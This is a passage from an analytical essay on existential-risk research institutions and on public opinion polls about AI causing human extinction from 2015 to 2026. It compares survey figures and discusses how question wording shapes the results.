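This is good evidence of how a few headlines affect individual readers. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, and almost none about editors, legislators and funders, who do have fixed budgets. A foundation that gives a million dollars to research on superintelligence can't give the same million to research on biased hiring software. But FLI's recent alliance with teachers and actors suggests that the two kinds of concern can reinforce each other politically, since a law that makes AI companies more accountable could address both.

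### Work that moved elsewhere

Much of the research FHI and MIRI once did almost alone now takes place inside AI companies. Jan Leike, who spent time at FHI, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Every major language model now relies on it. Leike later led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Owain Evans and two of FHI's research scholars helped create a test of whether models tell the truth, which the main developers still use. The companies have an advantage in this research because they can experiment on their own most advanced models.

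Governments have taken over some of the research units' other work. In November 2023, Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. The United States and other countries created similar bodies. A decade earlier, researchers at FHI and CSER could only recommend measures like these in reports.

The new arrangement has weaknesses that the old one lacked. A company's safety researchers study products that their employer wants to sell, and a government can change what its institute works on after an election. Both also concentrate on AI, so they have little reason to ask whether the next million pounds would do more good spent on vaccines, food reserves or preventing a nuclear war, which was one of the questions FHI and CSER set out to answer.

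## Public opinion on extinction, 2015 to 2026

In the spring of 2015, a few months after warnings from Hawking and Musk made headlines, Monmouth University pollsters telephoned 1,005 American adults and asked how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Sixteen percent were very worried and 28 percent somewhat worried, while 55 percent were not too worried or not worried at all. The pollsters repeated the question in January 2023, when 55 percent were worried and 44 percent were not.

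The 2015 result overstates how alarmed the public was. According to the polling company YouGov (2023), only 5 percent of Britons chose robots or AI in 2016 when asked to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Concern had risen on both measures by 2023, and the British figures suggest that most of the rise came after the start of 2022.

### What changed between 2015 and 2023

Thirty percent of the Americans in the 2015 poll had never heard the term "artificial intelligence", and only 12 percent had heard a lot about recent developments. Many of those who said they were worried were therefore reacting to a short description the interviewer had just read out. The interviewer had also just asked about armed drones that decide which buildings to attack and machines that run safety at nuclear power plants, and those questions may have made people more anxious.

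Fifty-four percent of people with no more than a high school education were worried about AI, compared with 28 percent of college graduates. In the 2013 four-country survey, education had made no significant difference to how likely people thought extinction was, so worry about AI was probably not just the same general pessimism.

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 60 percent of respondents to a Monmouth University (2023) poll had heard of it or of similar products. Most opinions about AI had barely changed. The poll found that 41 percent expected AI to do more harm than good, compared with 42 percent in 2015, and 73 percent expected it to hurt jobs and the economy, compared with 72 percent. Fear for humanity's existence was one of the few things that had grown, rising by 11 points. The 2023 sample had only 805 people and a margin of error of 5.7 points, but chance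 alone would rarely produce a rise that large.

In both years, people who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing. If news reports were frightening people, those who followed the news most closely should have been the most worried. The reports may still have frightened them, though, if they liked the technology more to begin with. In 2015, at least, people who had heard a lot about AI were much more likely than others to think it would improve the quality of life.

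### Competing with nuclear war

YouGov's British respondents chose from a list of possible causes that also included a meteor, an alien invasion and a zombie outbreak. The company asked 1,128 Americans the same question in August 2025.

| Cause | Britain, 2016 | Britain, early 2022 | Britain, 2023 | US, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 38% | 61% | 55% | 55% |
| Climate change | 31% | 41% | 38% | 34% |
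| A pandemic | 27% | about 30% | 29% | 26% |
| Robots or AI | 5% | 7% | 17% | 16% |

Between 2016 and early 2022, the share of Britons who chose AI hardly changed. By then, most risk research units had considered AI their main concern for years, and donors had spent millions on making it safe. The share rose by ten points in the next 15 months. YouGov ran the 2023 poll shortly after leading researchers and executives had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, so the result may partly reflect that week's news. But the American figure two years later was almost the same, which is some evidence that the change lasted.

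News can affect these answers. In January 2022, 43 percent of Britons chose nuclear war. When YouGov asked again after Russia invaded Ukraine, 61 percent did, while the figures for other causes were almost unchanged.

More Britons also came to think the government should have contingency plans for threats from robots or AI. The share rose from 27 percent in 2016 to 43 percent in January 2022, according to YouGov, and to 64 percent in 2023. This is much higher than the share who chose AI as a likely cause of extinction, but people can want a plan for something they don't expect to kill everyone.

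About one in ten Britons thought human extinction was likely in their lifetime in 2023, much the same as the year before, despite the year's headlines about AI. They seem to have added AI to their list of possible causes without changing their minds about how likely extinction was.

The 2016 poll also casts doubt on the 2013 result, in which 19 percent of Britons put the chance of extinction within a century at 50 percent or more. When YouGov asked in 2016 when humanity would die out, only 2 percent said within the next 100 years. Another 8 percent said within 500 years, and 30 percent said never. The 2013 survey's answer scale probably explains most of the difference.

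### Why the answers differ so much

Question format explains more of the gap between Monmouth's 44 percent and YouGov's 5 percent than the difference between Americans and Britons does. In June 2025, 43 percent of Americans told YouGov (2025) that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI causing the end of the human race. Less than two months later, in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 16 percent of Americans chose AI from the list. Someone who is somewhat worried about AI, but more worried about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, counts as worried in the June survey but has no choices left for AI in the August one.

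Concern also differs from a judgement of probability. People can be very concerned about a plane crash because it would be terrible, while knowing it is extremely unlikely. Asking people whether they agree with a strong statement can be even more misleading. In 2017, half the respondents in a Morning Consult poll agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022). But when Rethink Priorities (2023) let Americans choose among several threats, only about 4 percent chose AI.

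Asking people to choose three items from a list can even change which group looks more worried. In August 2025, 18 percent of Republicans chose AI, compared with 12 percent of Democrats. But 56 percent of Democrats had used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12 percent of Republicans. When the question is about AI alone, the American left is now more worried than the right. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were concerned in September 2026. In 2023 the figures were 42 and 45 percent, so nearly all of the change was among liberals. Some of the contrast with the August 2025 results may therefore be due to opinion changing between the two surveys.

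Another comparison suggests that people do not add up dangers consistently. In a 2026 YouGov survey, 41 percent of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. That spring, 45 percent were concerned that AI would. AI is a technology, so the first figure should be at least as high as the second. The difference could be chance, but the broader question also covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and these did not visibly increase the total.

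### What people name without a list

In the summer of 2024, Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years (*British public perception of existential risks*, 2024). They offered no suggestions. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work by hand.

Fifty-eight percent named climate change, 42 percent nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, and 37 percent pandemics. A quarter named asteroids or other events in space. Nine percent named AI, and about as many named natural disasters. Earlier researchers using the same method had found that about 7 percent named AI in the United States and 11 percent in the Netherlands.

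Most people in this survey gave three answers, whereas YouGov's respondents chose about two on average. This helps explain why climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics had a higher combined share than in YouGov's 2023 poll. AI should have gained from the extra answers too, but its share was only about half of YouGov's 17 percent. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until they see it on a list, or that some think of it but worry about looking silly. If they are right about the embarrassment, the ridicule Price complained about in 2012 was still having some effect.

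The open question also allowed more varied answers, and supporters of Reform, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI. Elsey and Moss had no firm explanation, but thought these voters might simply have had room to name AI because fewer of them named climate change.

### American opinion since 2023

In April 2023, shortly after FLI published its pause letter, YouGov first asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. It surveyed 20,810 adults, an unusually large sample. The respondents had just read a message in favour of a pause, which could have made them more worried. However, a smaller survey later that month with modified questions found the same level of concern. YouGov has repeated the question several times.

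| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November to December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March to April 2026 | 45% |

Concern fell by ten points to a low at the end of 2024 and then recovered, but in the spring of 2026 it was no higher than three years earlier, although AI had improved enormously. MarketingProfs reported that even at the low, 49 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned. Monmouth, by contrast, found that how much people had heard about AI made little difference, though saying you know a lot about a subject is not quite the same as having heard a lot about it.

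Polls from the autumn of 2026 show more worry. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on a Politico poll from earlier that month, in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described the result as fear, but people can see a moderate risk without being afraid.

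These polls followed new warnings from inside the industry. On 8 September a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned, saying neither company was acting responsibly. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a senior safety researcher at one of the largest AI companies then put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten.

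It is hard to tell how much of the difference between YouGov's 45 percent and Quinnipiac's 73 percent is a real increase. YouGov lets people answer "not sure", and 18 percent did so in the spring of 2026. Excluding them raises the concerned share to 54 percent. The same adjustment raises YouGov's April 2023 figure from 46 to 53 percent, close to Monmouth's 55 percent that January. Only about 2 percent gave Quinnipiac no answer, so the "not sure" option accounts for roughly a third of the gap. Quinnipiac also asked about a possible threat to survival, which is easier to worry about than the end of the human race. The rest of the gap may be a response to the September warnings, but a single Quinnipiac poll can't show this.

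### How likely do people think it is?

Estimates of probability vary even more than levels of concern. In March 2023 the research company Public First offered Americans six options for the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a hundred years, and the median answer was 1 percent. In June, Rethink Priorities asked about extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 15 percent, though its most common answer was still about 1 percent, because many people gave much higher numbers. Public First's list had two options below 1 percent, which made it easy to give a low answer.

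In October 2025, 53 percent of respondents to a YouGov poll for Yahoo said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. But 61 percent also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence (Android Central, 2025). If everyone answered both questions, at least 14 percent expected AI to destroy humanity without ever surpassing human intelligence. That is possible, because a machine of limited intelligence could start a nuclear war. A more probable explanation for the answers is that many people call almost any dramatic prediction "somewhat likely".

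### Britain and beyond the West

British answers also depend on the question. In December 2025, 75 percent of Britons told YouGov they were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. That is more than four times the share who chose AI from the list in 2023, and rising concern over two and a half years can hardly explain the gap. When King's College London (2026) asked a plainer question in April 2026, 41 percent of people in Britain said they were afraid of AI, and 24 percent thought it was positive for humanity.

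Opinion outside the West seems more favourable to AI. *What does the public think about AI*, in which GovAI (the group that left FHI in 2021) reviewed earlier polls, found that people in China and India were more positive about AI than people in Britain or the United States. This finding is about general attitudes and does not show that Chinese and Indian people think extinction less likely. Many AI researchers are enthusiastic about the technology and still think it very dangerous.

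### Worry and votes

Few people who expect AI to cause human extinction treat AI as a leading political issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken around the start of June. Twenty-seven percent said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all respondents named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top-two issue.

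That leaves about 2 percent of voters who both expected extinction and named AI among their top two priorities. They make up roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction, compared with one in 17 of all voters. The percentages are rounded, so the comparison is rough, but believing that AI would end humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether people named it as a priority.

Saying that voters "don't care" is too strong, since they could choose only two issues and had little room for anything besides prices, healthcare and the economy. In Britain, too, the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) found in June that people most often named the cost of living, at 88 percent, followed by the health service and the economy. But if a quarter of voters firmly believed that a technology now in development would kill everyone, more of them would surely have put it ahead of grocery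 bills. Many probably meant that extinction was conceivable, or that it would come long after their own lifetimes.

People worry more about AI's ordinary harms than about extinction. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, *AI* (2026), 63 percent were very concerned about fake video and audio, 45 percent about the replacement of jobs, and 18 percent about the end of the human race. Most people also don't have Bostrom's scenario chiefly in mind. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm on their own.

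Americans nonetheless support restrictions when pollsters ask about them. Eighty-six percent told Quinnipiac University that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and a larger group wanted them to slow down. In October 2026, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Voting for stricter rules would probably annoy few people, but it might not win a politician many votes.

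### Engineered diseases and nanotechnology

Covid-19 had little effect on how many Britons chose a pandemic as a possible cause of human extinction. The share was 27 percent in 2016, 30 percent in January 2022 and 29 percent in 2023. The share who wanted the government to have plans for a pandemic rose by 11 points between 2016 and 2022, to 84 percent. These answers make sense together, because Covid-19 showed that a disease could do terrible damage around the world and that nearly everyone could survive it.

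None of these figures measures how many people feared an engineered disease, because YouGov's list has only one entry for pandemics, whatever their origin. Elsey and Moss created a separate category for people who mentioned experiments or bioterrorism, and the 37 percent who named pandemics in their survey gave no such cause. Polls about extinction have therefore included little about the possibility that people might make a pandemic themselves, which was what worried biologists most after 2011.

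Nanotechnology has almost entirely disappeared from polls on extinction. YouGov's 2025 American poll left it out of a list of 11 named causes that included solar flares, a religious apocalypse and the bees dying out, which 11 percent chose. Elsey and Moss had no category for it either, so they would have counted any answer that mentioned it under technology in general.
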